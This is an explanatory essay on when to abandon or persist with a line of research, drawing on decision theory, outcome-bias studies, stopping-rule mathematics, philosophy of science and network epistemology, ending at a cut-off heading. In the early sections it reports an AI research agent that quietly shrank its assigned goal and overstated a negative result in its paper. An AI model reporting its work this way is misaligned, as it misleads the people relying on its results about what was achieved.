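# Evaluating decisions to abandon or persist with a line of research

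## What counts as abandoning a line of research

Abandoning a line of research means ending work on it with no plan to resume it. Researchers and their funders often make this decision, usually before anyone can tell whether the work would have succeeded. Suppose a laboratory team has spent four months on a coating meant to make batteries last longer, and the coated cells lose capacity as fast as the plain ones. The team could try a thicker coat, put the coating aside until a better machine arrives in the spring, or leave coatings alone and work on the electrolyte instead. It could also settle for a paper showing that the coating does no harm, give its samples to another laboratory that still has hopes for them, or stop the work altogether.

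Only that last choice is abandonment in the full sense, and even then it matters what exactly the team stops.

### A line and its levels

A line of research is a sequence of experiments or arguments that pursues one question by one approach. Lines can be nested. The battery team has a hypothesis (this coating, at this thickness, slows the fading) within a method (coatings) within a project (batteries that last longer). Dropping something at one level is often part of persisting at the level above, since a team that never dropped a failed coating would never get to one that works. Knowing that a team gave up after four months is therefore of little use unless we also know whether it gave up the hypothesis, the method or the project.

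Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, faced this choice in 2025. It had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, ideally ones a person can understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier, did this almost perfectly. Detectors that used about twenty autoencoder features coped with familiar requests but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

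The team then lost confidence in the hypothesis that autoencoder features would carry over better to unfamiliar cases, and gave the method lower priority "for the moment". But it kept the project because it still regarded interpreting the concepts inside a model as a crucial problem.

AI research agents make the levels easier to see because they leave a log of their steps. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, reads the result and picks the next step. It can continue for hours or days without a person approving each step.

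In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage. One question called for a detector that would warn when a model for tabular data was facing data unlike its training data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all six within fourteen hours, on tests that Kirgis and colleagues judged small and weak. It had about 110 hours left but never changed its approach again. The agent therefore gave up very easily on individual hypotheses but never started the project over, even though its own automated reviews kept coming back negative.

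### Pausing, changing method, shrinking the goal, handing over

A pause is a halt with a plan to resume, either on a set date or, as often happens in research, when a condition is met. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "not committing to giving up" and could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if they found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the tool's core problems. That counts as a pause, though a loose one. A group that never wants to admit abandoning anything can always attach such a condition, so it is worth checking later whether anyone resumed the work.

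Clinical trials offer a rare chance to check whether stopped research was abandoned or only paused. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) uses the American trial registry's definition, under which a "terminated" trial has stopped early and will not resume. Looser definitions also count many trials that were only paused. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, a study of 312 discontinued trials in mainland China, found that 90 of them (29%) had restarted. Problems with the trial's protocol, which a sponsor can often fix, accounted for 31% of the halts among the restarted trials and 13% among all 312.

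People also make unplanned returns to approaches they had set aside. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of code by people and by two AI agents in seven machine-learning competitions. The best human competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where a return was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the earlier version. One agent returned once in all its runs, and the other never did. The comparison is rough because people worked over weeks and the agents had twelve hours. Still, setting an approach aside was almost always final for these two agents, but not for the best human competitors.

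A researcher who changes methods ends one line of research but continues a larger one. Yan and colleagues count as a "pivot" any edit that changes the underlying model, the representation of the data, the objective or the validation scheme. People pivoted on 25% of their edits, one agent on 9% and the other on 58%. These figures are not rates of abandonment, because a competitor who swaps one model for another is still in the competition.

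Shrinking the goal is harder to spot because it can look like finishing. After its six failures, the agent in the detector experiment argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting the negative result. The project would be listed as complete, but the agent had been asked for a detector and had stopped trying to build one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their instructions required a paper and gave the agent no option to abstain, which may have pushed it this way. A reasonable test is whether the result would have counted as success under the original goal. If not, the original line has ended and a smaller one has replaced it.

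When a group hands its work over, its own part in the line ends but the line continues. Something similar happened with sparse autoencoders, which other groups kept studying without any formal handover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew in advance and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This was more bad news for the method, but the field learned it even though one prominent team had turned to other things. By contrast, three of the 367 trials that Yerunkar and colleagues examined ended because the principal investigator left.

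### Three questions about a decision to stop

When someone has clearly abandoned a line of research, asking whether that was a mistake combines three questions that can have different answers. Was the choice right given the evidence available at the time? Did it turn out well? Were the stated reasons sound?

How a decision to abandon or persist turns out depends largely on whether the line was viable, meaning that it would have succeeded if pursued long enough with the resources at hand. Nobody knows this at the time. A team can be right to drop a viable line if the evidence suggested it would fail, or if other work seemed a better use of the same months. Dropping a hopeless line can also be the wrong decision, if the team had no good reason to think it was hopeless and was just lucky.

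People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the difference averaged 0.70. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study with 692 participants, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

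In a further experiment with monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people also thought worse of a choice when the option not taken turned out well. A team is in this situation when it drops a method and a rival then makes it work.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes can be evidence about the quality of decisions. If the judge cannot find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. People can also learn the real odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. But when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, a single result cannot show that the choice was wrong.

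The stated reasons for a decision should be judged separately from the decision itself, because other people act on them. Suppose the battery team stops because a rival has found a much better electrolyte, but writes in its final report that coatings do not work. The decision to stop may be sound, but the stated reason is false and will mislead the next laboratory that considers coatings.

The detector experiment has a milder version of the same fault. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" in claiming that no useful signal existed inside the model after testing a few that failed.

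Knowing only that a clinical trial stopped tells an outsider little about whether the treatment works, because in three collections of stopped trials, most stopped for reasons other than evidence that it did not. Yerunkar and colleagues found that, of 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals, 22% gave a scientific reason and only 9% cited futility, meaning signs that the treatment was not going to work. Nearly half had failed to enrol enough patients. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that 12.7% of stopped trials failed on efficacy or safety. The Chinese study, which covers only drug trials, has a higher figure for futility or lack of efficacy, 22.4%, but commercial or strategic decisions were still more common.

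### The asymmetry of evidence

If the battery team continues for another year, it will end up with either a coating that works or a much stronger case against coatings. That case wouldn't be conclusive, since a viable line can fail for a year. If the team stops, it will know no more about the coating than it did at four months. These decisions are hard to judge mostly because continuing tends to reveal whether a line was good and stopping usually doesn't.

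The asymmetry leaves gaps and also biases people toward underrating options. People keep trying the options they overrate and so discover their mistake, but they never discover that they have underrated an option if they avoid it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never again sits on any stove, hot or cold.

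*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples an option twice. The option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples; otherwise, the learner takes only one more. The learner then estimates the option's value by averaging all the payoffs. The mean estimate across learners is −0.141 rather than zero, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative estimate.

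Nobody here reasons carelessly. A lucky start of +1 shrinks, on average, to 1/6 once ten more payoffs dilute it, while an unlucky start of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With *k* first samples, *h* more after a good start, *l* more after a bad one and a standard deviation of σ, the expected error is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

Abandonment is the case where *l* is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula then gives an error of about −0.235, two-thirds larger than before.

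More careful statistics help only partly. Denrell shows that learners who update by Bayes's rule, and so give small samples their proper weight, are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the average value of the options they might have faced, and a minority of high estimates makes up the difference. The model treats an option as a fixed source of payoffs, whereas people improve research methods as they go. It also doesn't show that any particular dropped line was a good one. But it gives a reason to expect a laboratory's low opinions of what it dropped early to be less reliable than its opinions of what it kept.

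When a team stops, the evidence it has already collected can also go unreported. In Germany, 35% of terminated trials reported results in any form, compared with 78% of completed trials. The gap was much smaller in California, at 72% and 87%, so the loss is not inevitable. Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski (1995), in *Learning from Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects*, surveyed companies about software projects they had abandoned and found that most kept no records of them and made no formal effort to learn what had gone wrong.

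The record has outcomes for the lines of research that continued but few for the rest, a problem statisticians call selective labels. This makes it far easier to see when someone was wrong to persist than when someone was wrong to stop. The record shows that a project ran for three years and failed, but not that a project would have worked if it had continued for another month.

### Who needs a score

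A research manager who promotes people for good judgement needs a way to tell it from good luck. A funder deciding on renewals needs one too, but it knows much less about what happened to the grants it didn't renew than about those it did.

People who train or supervise AI research agents face the same problem many times over, because agents make these choices quickly and in large numbers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a common way of working in which a researcher gives an instruction, the agent carries it out and presents the results, and the researcher accepts them, asks for revisions or changes direction. A person still makes the larger decisions to stop, but bases them on what the agent has presented. In more autonomous systems the agent makes those decisions too, and its developers have to decide how much of this to allow.

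Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, made it difficult for agents to change course. They ran groups of six agents that chose their own research directions. Each agent had to submit a proposal to a supervising agent and commit to it for a fixed period. The supervisor approved a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software was unavailable. The agents also had to stop at intervals and reassess their work, with prompts that often asked them to weigh persistence against changing course too early.

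Du and Chung measured success by the share of an existing paper's findings that agents rediscovered without having seen the paper. On one task, the share was 75.8% with both the commitment and reassessment mechanisms and 57.9% with neither. The difference is large, but it doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed. The test also somewhat favours persistence, because its question came from a paper that human researchers had already completed successfully. An agent that kept going in roughly the right direction therefore had findings to reach. In ordinary research, a supervisor has to judge each request to change course without knowing whether there is anything to find.

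## When stopping is the right decision

A team should stop a line of research when the expected gain from further work no longer exceeds its cost. The expected gain is the value of success multiplied by the chance that further work will achieve it. The cost includes opportunity cost, which is what the same people and money would produce in their best alternative use. It excludes time and money already spent, because the team can't recover them whatever it decides. Past work matters to the decision only through what the team learned from it about the line.

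### A worked example

Suppose a line of research is viable with probability 0.4. If it is viable, each month of work has a 0.2 chance of success, and if it isn't, no amount of work will succeed. Success is worth 20 and ends the project. Each month of work costs 1, including opportunity cost.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the line is viable. Another month then brings success with probability 0.2*p*, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 20 × *p*, or 4*p*. This covers the month's cost of 1 as long as

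$$p \ge \frac{1}{0.2 \times 20} = 0.25$$

The team starts at 0.4, so the first month is worth working. Each failed month is a mild piece of bad news, because a viable line would have had one chance in five of succeeding. By Bayes's rule, the probability after *n* failed months is

$$p_n = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8^n}{0.4 \times 0.8^n + 0.6}$$

| Failed months so far | Probability that the line is viable | Expected gain from the next month | Decision |
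|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.60 | continue |
| 1 | 0.348 | 1.39 | continue |
| 2 | 0.299 | 1.20 | continue |
| 3 | 0.254 | 1.02 | continue |
| 4 | 0.214 | 0.86 | stop |

The team should therefore stop after four failures. The model comes from Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, who use it to study how to pay researchers whose effort the employer cannot see. With *c* for the monthly cost, *v* for the value of success, λ for the monthly chance of success on a viable line and *p*₀ for the starting probability, the last month worth working is

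$$t = 1 + \frac{\log\left(\frac{c}{\lambda v - c}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)}{\log(1-\lambda)}$$

rounded down. Here that gives 4.1, so the fourth month is the last.

Halac and colleagues point out that a more capable researcher may be right to stop sooner. If a team's monthly chance of success on a viable line were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the team should quit after three failures. A better team gains more from each month on a viable line, but it also learns more from each month that fails. The number of months a team lasted is therefore a poor measure of its perseverance. The AI agent's pace in the detector experiment would have been fine if each test had been likely to expose a working design, but its tests were so weak that each failure should have lowered its confidence only a little.

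### Why looking one month ahead is enough here

The table compares stopping now with working one more month. It leaves out longer plans, such as working three more months and then stopping, but including them wouldn't change the decision in this example. Failure can only lower the probability, so once the next month isn't worth its cost, no later month will be either. A three-month plan would then consist of months that each lose money on average.

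Mathematicians call such a problem monotone if, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it will keep favouring stopping whatever happens next. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves that looking one step ahead is the best rule for monotone problems with a fixed last date. The proof extends to problems with no last date when, as here, the payoff is a bounded reward minus a cost that keeps growing.

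In other problems only half of this holds. If one more step is worth taking on its own, continuing is right, but if it isn't, stopping may still be wrong. The chapter gives an example in which stopping now yields 1, stopping after one step yields 0, and stopping after two yields 2. Someone who looks only one step ahead would stop immediately and get 1 instead of 2. Research can easily have this structure, for instance when a team must spend a month building an instrument before it can measure anything. Partial results also break the pattern, since an encouraging one can raise the probability again.

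### How many good lines a correct rule drops

Suppose a hundred teams each take up a line like this one and all follow the rule. About 24 succeed within four months. The other 76 stop, although about 16 of them had a viable line. Their records look the same as those of the 60 teams with hopeless lines, since all 76 had four failures. A correct rule will therefore drop some viable lines, and a manager who wanted to drop none would have to keep funding the hopeless ones indefinitely.

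Stopping too early and stopping too late both lose value. A team that quits after its first failure, three months early, loses 0.59 on average. A team that has failed four times and then works up to three more months loses an average of 0.79. These averages cover only teams that reach the point of making the mistake. Fewer teams reach a fourth failure, so the total losses across all hundred lines are closer, at 54 for stopping early and 60 for stopping late. Following the correct rule yields 114 in total, so either mistake loses about half of the possible value.

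Small errors in deciding when to stop hardly matter. After three failures, the fourth month has an expected profit of only 0.02, so nobody should think less of a team for skipping it.

### Work that informs without succeeding

Suppose that after the fourth failure someone proposes a test that would take a month, cost 1 and show for certain whether the line is viable, but could not itself produce the success. If the line is viable, pursuing it to the end takes five months and leaves a profit of 15 on average. The chance that it is viable is 0.214, so the test is worth about 3.2, which is more than it costs. The team should run it, even though it is a pure loss over that month alone, and stop only if the test shows that the line is not viable.

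Economists call the value of being free to act on a result option value. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) includes it in its funding rules because a funder can review a project at each stage and stop it. Assuming that the funder had to pay for the whole project would undervalue the project.

Option value can also be an excuse to continue, since almost any experiment teaches something. That value depends on how well the test separates viable lines from hopeless ones. If the test passed every viable line but also three in ten of the hopeless ones, its value would fall from 3.2 to about 0.98, and it would no longer be worth running.

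Even looking two steps ahead can miss the value of information. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a statistician estimating the rate of a rare event, expected about once in a hundred observations. Each observation has a small cost, and neither one nor two more seem worth it. But taking one, and then deciding whether to take forty more, is better than stopping at once. The first probably won't show the event, but if it does, the estimate changes enough to justify the other forty.

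### When several lines compete

So far the monthly cost of 1 has included opportunity cost. Now suppose it covers only direct expenses, and the team has a large supply of untried lines just like this one. The first month on any of them has an expected profit of 0.6, so a month on the old line costs 1.6 once that forgone profit is counted. The threshold therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the team should switch after a single failure. If opening a new line costs an extra 0.5, the best long-run plan is to give each line two months. Judging a decision to stop thus requires knowing what else the team could have worked on, which reports of failed projects seldom include.

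Choosing between a familiar line of research and an untried one is often called the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. The untried line may be worth trying first even if it looks worse on average. Suppose one project is sure to yield 9 and another yields 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 2 to try, and the team can use only the better result. The safe project has the higher average, but trying the risky one first earns 10.2 on average after costs, against 9.4 for trying the safe one first, because the team can skip the safe project if the risky one works.

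Weitzman (1979) solved the general problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Each option gets a reservation price, the guaranteed payoff at which a searcher would no longer try it, and the searcher tries the options in order of that price. In Weitzman's example, retold in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the option to try first has a lower expected value, a higher cost and more variance than the other option.

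These calculations treat the lines as independent. Often they aren't, since a hard problem can make several approaches fail. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of them sound or flawed, to a problem that may be easy or hard. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give every approach the same amount of work and never return to an earlier one. If the researcher doesn't know, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. When a second approach also fails, this suggests that the problem is hard, which may partly explain why the first failed, even if it was sound. It also makes a new approach less attractive.

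In one of Wu's numerical examples, the researcher leaves the first approach at time 1.06, works on the second until 2.12 and then divides effort between the two until 2.25. It can therefore be right to drop an approach and later return to it without any new evidence about that approach. This is one reason the best human competitors in the machine-learning contests might have gained from returning to old approaches.

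### Judging these decisions by their results

Suppose the 76 teams that should stop after four failures all continue for up to three more months. About eight of them will succeed and look far-sighted, and the teams that stopped on time will look timid by comparison. But the 76 teams together will work for about 220 months, which will cost 220 and earn 160.

People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In Baron and Hershey's experiment with monetary gambles, forty students rated the thinking behind each choice on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his thinking 15.1 on average when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Across all the cases where the person had turned down the riskier option, the difference averaged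 5.03 points. When the person had taken the riskier option, winning rather than losing raised the rating by 9.91 points.

Results also affect whom people trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose gambles for both of them. Each gamble was a draw from one of two decks, and a red card paid them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck and a black card was a reason to leave it, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the fellow student choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

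People who agree that results shouldn't count can still be influenced by them when they judge a decision. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight participants asked about this said results shouldn't count, but as a group those seven had rated successes higher. In Aiyer and colleagues' larger replication, the outcome shifted ratings by 0.64 standard deviations among people who rejected judging by results. This may be partly because a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger objection than it did before. Baron and Hershey found signs of this in ratings of physicians' decisions, but not in ratings of patients' own decisions, so it can't be the whole explanation.

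They suggest reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. For a dropped line of research, that means rebuilding something like the table above from what the team knew after each month, before looking at what became of the idea.

In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. But for the same payoff, going from a 10% chance to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 80% to 90%. A team with a long shot may therefore neglect easy ways to improve its chances, and then abandon the line of research because it looks weak.

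### When the numbers are guesses

The standard is weakest in its inputs, because nobody knows how many battery coatings in a hundred would work or what a working one would be worth. If the team in the example had started with a probability of success of 0.3 instead of 0.4, it should have stopped after two failures. At 0.5, it should have stopped after five, and at 0.2 it should never have begun. If success were worth 40 instead of 20, the team should have kept going until the seventh failure, and if it were worth 10, it should never have begun. Sensible people could choose any of these values, so the standard alone isn't enough to show that a team was wrong to quit after two months or to continue for seven.

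Moderately wrong guesses do little harm, though. If the true starting probability is 0.4, a team that guesses 0.3 loses 0.18 on average and one that guesses 0.5 loses 0.11, out of a possible 1.14. Large errors do much more harm. A team that continues for seven months because it overrates the prize loses 0.60, and a team that never starts loses the whole 1.14.

More seriously, people can adjust their guesses to suit what they already want to do. After the fourth failure, a team that wants a fifth month only has to decide that success is worth 24 instead of 20. One defence is to calculate how confident the team must have been at the start for continuing to make sense. With the original value and success rate, a fifth month requires initial confidence of at least 0.45, and a tenth month requires at least 0.71. A funder can ask whether the team was that confident and check the answer against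 the original proposal.

Records of many similar cases can replace some of the guesswork in deciding when to stop. Håkansson, Gottesman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments*, used past patients' records to estimate the chance that an untried treatment would beat those a patient had already tried. Few lines of research have that many similar cases to draw on.

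A team can also be wrong about what a failure means for the next attempt, and better estimates of the starting probability won't fix that. In the worked example, every failure makes the next month less promising. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models the opposite case. At most one of many projects will succeed, trying a project shows whether it is that one, and searching faster costs more per project. In this model, each failure makes every remaining project more likely to be the right one, and it is never best to stop.

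Nine failures may be a good reason to stop if a team was repeating one kind of attempt, but they may be no reason to stop if it was working through a list of ten. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one of ten equally likely compounds works, and that one test per compound settles the matter. The first compound has a 4% chance of working. After nine failures, the chance that any of the ten works has fallen from 40% to 6.25%, but all of that chance now belongs to the tenth compound, which makes it a better prospect than the first one was. If the first test was worth its price, the tenth is too. This effect is weaker when teams test their best candidates first, as they usually do.

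## What is right for one researcher and what is right for a field

In the worked example, success was worth 20 to the team, so the team should have stopped after four failed months. But other people usually gain from a research success too. Suppose the success is worth 40 in total, counting everyone who can use the result. By the same arithmetic, the work is then worth continuing until the seventh failed month. If the team works up to three more months after the fourth failure, it loses 0.79 on average, but the average net gain to everyone, including the team, is 1.31.

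Persisting can also be right for a researcher but not for the field. If two laboratories are close to finding the same battery coating, the first to find it gets all the credit, but battery makers get the coating only a little sooner than they would have from the other laboratory. Each team may therefore be right, for its own sake, to continue even when more teams are working on the problem than anyone else needs.

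### Ten chemists and two methods

A field can do badly even when each of its members makes a sensible choice. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives an example in which chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule as soon as possible. They can take X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that a chemist using X-rays is more likely to succeed, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

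In this argument, the community's goal is for somebody to find the structure, no matter who. The argument assumes that each method has a ceiling, a chance of success that no number of workers can exceed, because the method may not suit the problem. It also assumes that each extra worker brings a method closer to its ceiling but adds less than the one before, and that each chemist picks the more promising method without considering what the others are doing.

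In one version, Kitcher gives a method with *n* workers a chance of success of $p(1-e^{-kn})$, where *p* is the ceiling and *k* is how quickly the method responds to effort. At most one of the two methods can succeed, so their chances add up. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.3, and the ceilings are 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. A chemist working alone would have a 15.6% chance with X-rays and 7.8% with models. The group's chances are:

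| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 71.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 69.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 28.5% |

The tenth chemist on X-rays adds only 1.0 percentage point, whereas the same person would add 7.8 points as the first model-builder. With *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on X-rays is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

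which here comes to 6.2. In a group of three or fewer, everyone should use X-rays, because even the third X-ray worker still adds more than a first model-builder would.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. If each could succeed independently, the best split would be seven and three, with a 61% chance of success. Dividing the work would then add 4 percentage points instead of 14.

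Kitcher also asks what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have a 7.8% chance, so someone switches. A second chemist follows, and then nobody else gains by moving. By pursuing the prize, the chemists therefore give the group a 68.1% chance of success, close to the best it can do.

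Ambition doesn't help if a method yields little until enough people work on it. Suppose there are twenty chemists and the ceilings are the same, but progress follows an S-shaped curve and a method needs six workers to reach its ceiling. A lone model-builder would have a 2.2% chance of winning the prize, against 3.0% for staying with X-rays, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory of six switches together, each member's chance rises to 5%, and the chance that one of the twenty succeeds rises from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move several people at once may be good for a field.

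The claim that competition for credit will produce the best division of labour assumes that researchers know how many colleagues are using each method and how likely each method is to work. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a page about research by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening these two assumptions gives qualitatively different results. Their criticism doesn't affect the simpler point that some division of labour can be best. Weisberg and Muldoon made their own case for dividing the work, but Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that it fails, and that deliberately seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy.

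### Believing a theory and working on it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working to develop it). A chemist can build models, for example, while believing that X-rays are the better method. Laudan argued that researchers should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, but may reasonably pursue a newer one that has been solving problems faster. Abandoning a line of research means no longer pursuing it, so a researcher who has lost faith in an idea may still have reason to work on it.

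Kitcher doubts that this distinction is enough to justify working on the weaker theory. He argues that a person who only wants true beliefs should work on the theory that is more likely to be true, because developing a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory would then make sense only when other people are working on the stronger one. That seems too strict, since in Weitzman's search problem even a lone searcher may be right to try the less promising option first. But having colleagues who work on the stronger theory does give a researcher a further reason to work on the weaker one.

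Kitcher gives two examples. Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had dropped it. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks that both sciences were better off for having a few such people, even if their own choices were unreasonable. Priestley is the better test, because du Toit's theory turned out to be right, which makes his persistence easy to praise in hindsight. Priestley's theory was wrong, so any benefit to chemistry came from giving the old theory a last chance, and nobody has measured that benefit.

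### Does the standard need a deadline?

Philosophers of science have also tried to say when a whole approach has failed. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos describes a research programme as having a hard core of claims that its supporters protect and a belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the fact, or if the new predictions keep failing. For example, when Niels Bohr's atomic theory gave a wrong formula for the light emitted by certain molecules, his followers made the formula fit the data with an ad hoc change, replacing *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1).

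Lakatos denied that anyone could use this distinction to make an instant decision, because a degenerating programme can recover. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements kept disagreeing, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. The explanation came only after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that chemically identical substances can differ in atomic weight, which meant that chemists had been weighing mixtures. Lakatos held that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. That may be true for chemistry as a whole, but Stas would have had to wait fifty years for a solution that came from a different line of research.

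If a programme can always recover, it is unclear what the standard forbids. Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that the standard has practical force only if it includes a time limit. But any limit can be met with the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" The standard therefore either forbids nothing or depends on an arbitrary limit.

Lakatos replied that judging a programme is different from advising people what to do. A researcher may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must admit its poor record: "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But he thought journals should refuse to publish such a researcher's papers and foundations should refuse to fund the work.

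The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) treats Feyerabend's objection as still unanswered and compares the standard to a police force that can never arrest anyone. It also describes an embarrassing verdict from 1974, when Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

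Feyerabend's question of why not wait a little longer has an answer if waiting has a cost. In the worked example, the team should stop after the fourth failure because a fifth month would cost 1 and bring an expected gain of 0.86. A time limit derived this way isn't arbitrary, but it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. It also depends on whose gains those estimates count, which can't be determined from a programme's record of predictions.

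Lakatos's advice to funders is harder to defend. He wanted them to give young programmes some shelter from established rivals, but to stop funding older ones that were degenerating. If every foundation did this, researchers could stay with an unpopular approach only at their own expense, and ten chemists who depended on grants might all end up working with X-rays.

### How a field drops a good option too early

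Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know the odds from the start, researchers usually have to learn them, and a field stops learning about an option once it gives up on it. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a computer model that can be pictured as doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one actually works slightly more often, but the doctors think it might work slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and in each round gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. They then revise their opinions by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

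Using the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so if bad luck persuades every doctor to return to the old drug, the mistake becomes permanent. This is the hot stove effect across a whole profession. A single unlucky round can persuade every doctor to switch back when everyone sees all the results. If each doctor instead hears only from two neighbours in a ring, a few are more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to correct the error.

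Sparse networks like the ring reached the right answer more often, but more slowly. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with 100 doctors. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and averaged 20 rounds.

Stubbornness can protect a field in the same way. Zollman later found that doctors who begin with very strong opinions also keep both options open for longer. But according to a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, combining strong opinions with limited communication makes the disagreement last too long, and the group does worse than with either one alone.

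Research on peptic ulcers is the usual real-life example. Doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but returned to it when researchers identified *Helicobacter pylori* as the main cause. The received view, as *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021) calls it, is that the idea fell out of favour mainly because one large study, by a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, suggested that there were no bacteria in the stomach.

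Limited communication helps mainly when evidence is scarce and the options are nearly equal. In Zollman's original model, the new drug works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten doctors, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and that it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the group grew or as doctors treated more patients per round. But when two drugs are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm to each patient.

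In a related model, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring still does better than full communication when they do this 5% of the time, but it does worse when they do it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that there are better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results. Stubborn or exploratory researchers can keep testing an unpopular option while still using all the data, and a field can require more evidence before it drops a theory.

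### When persistence is reasonable for the person

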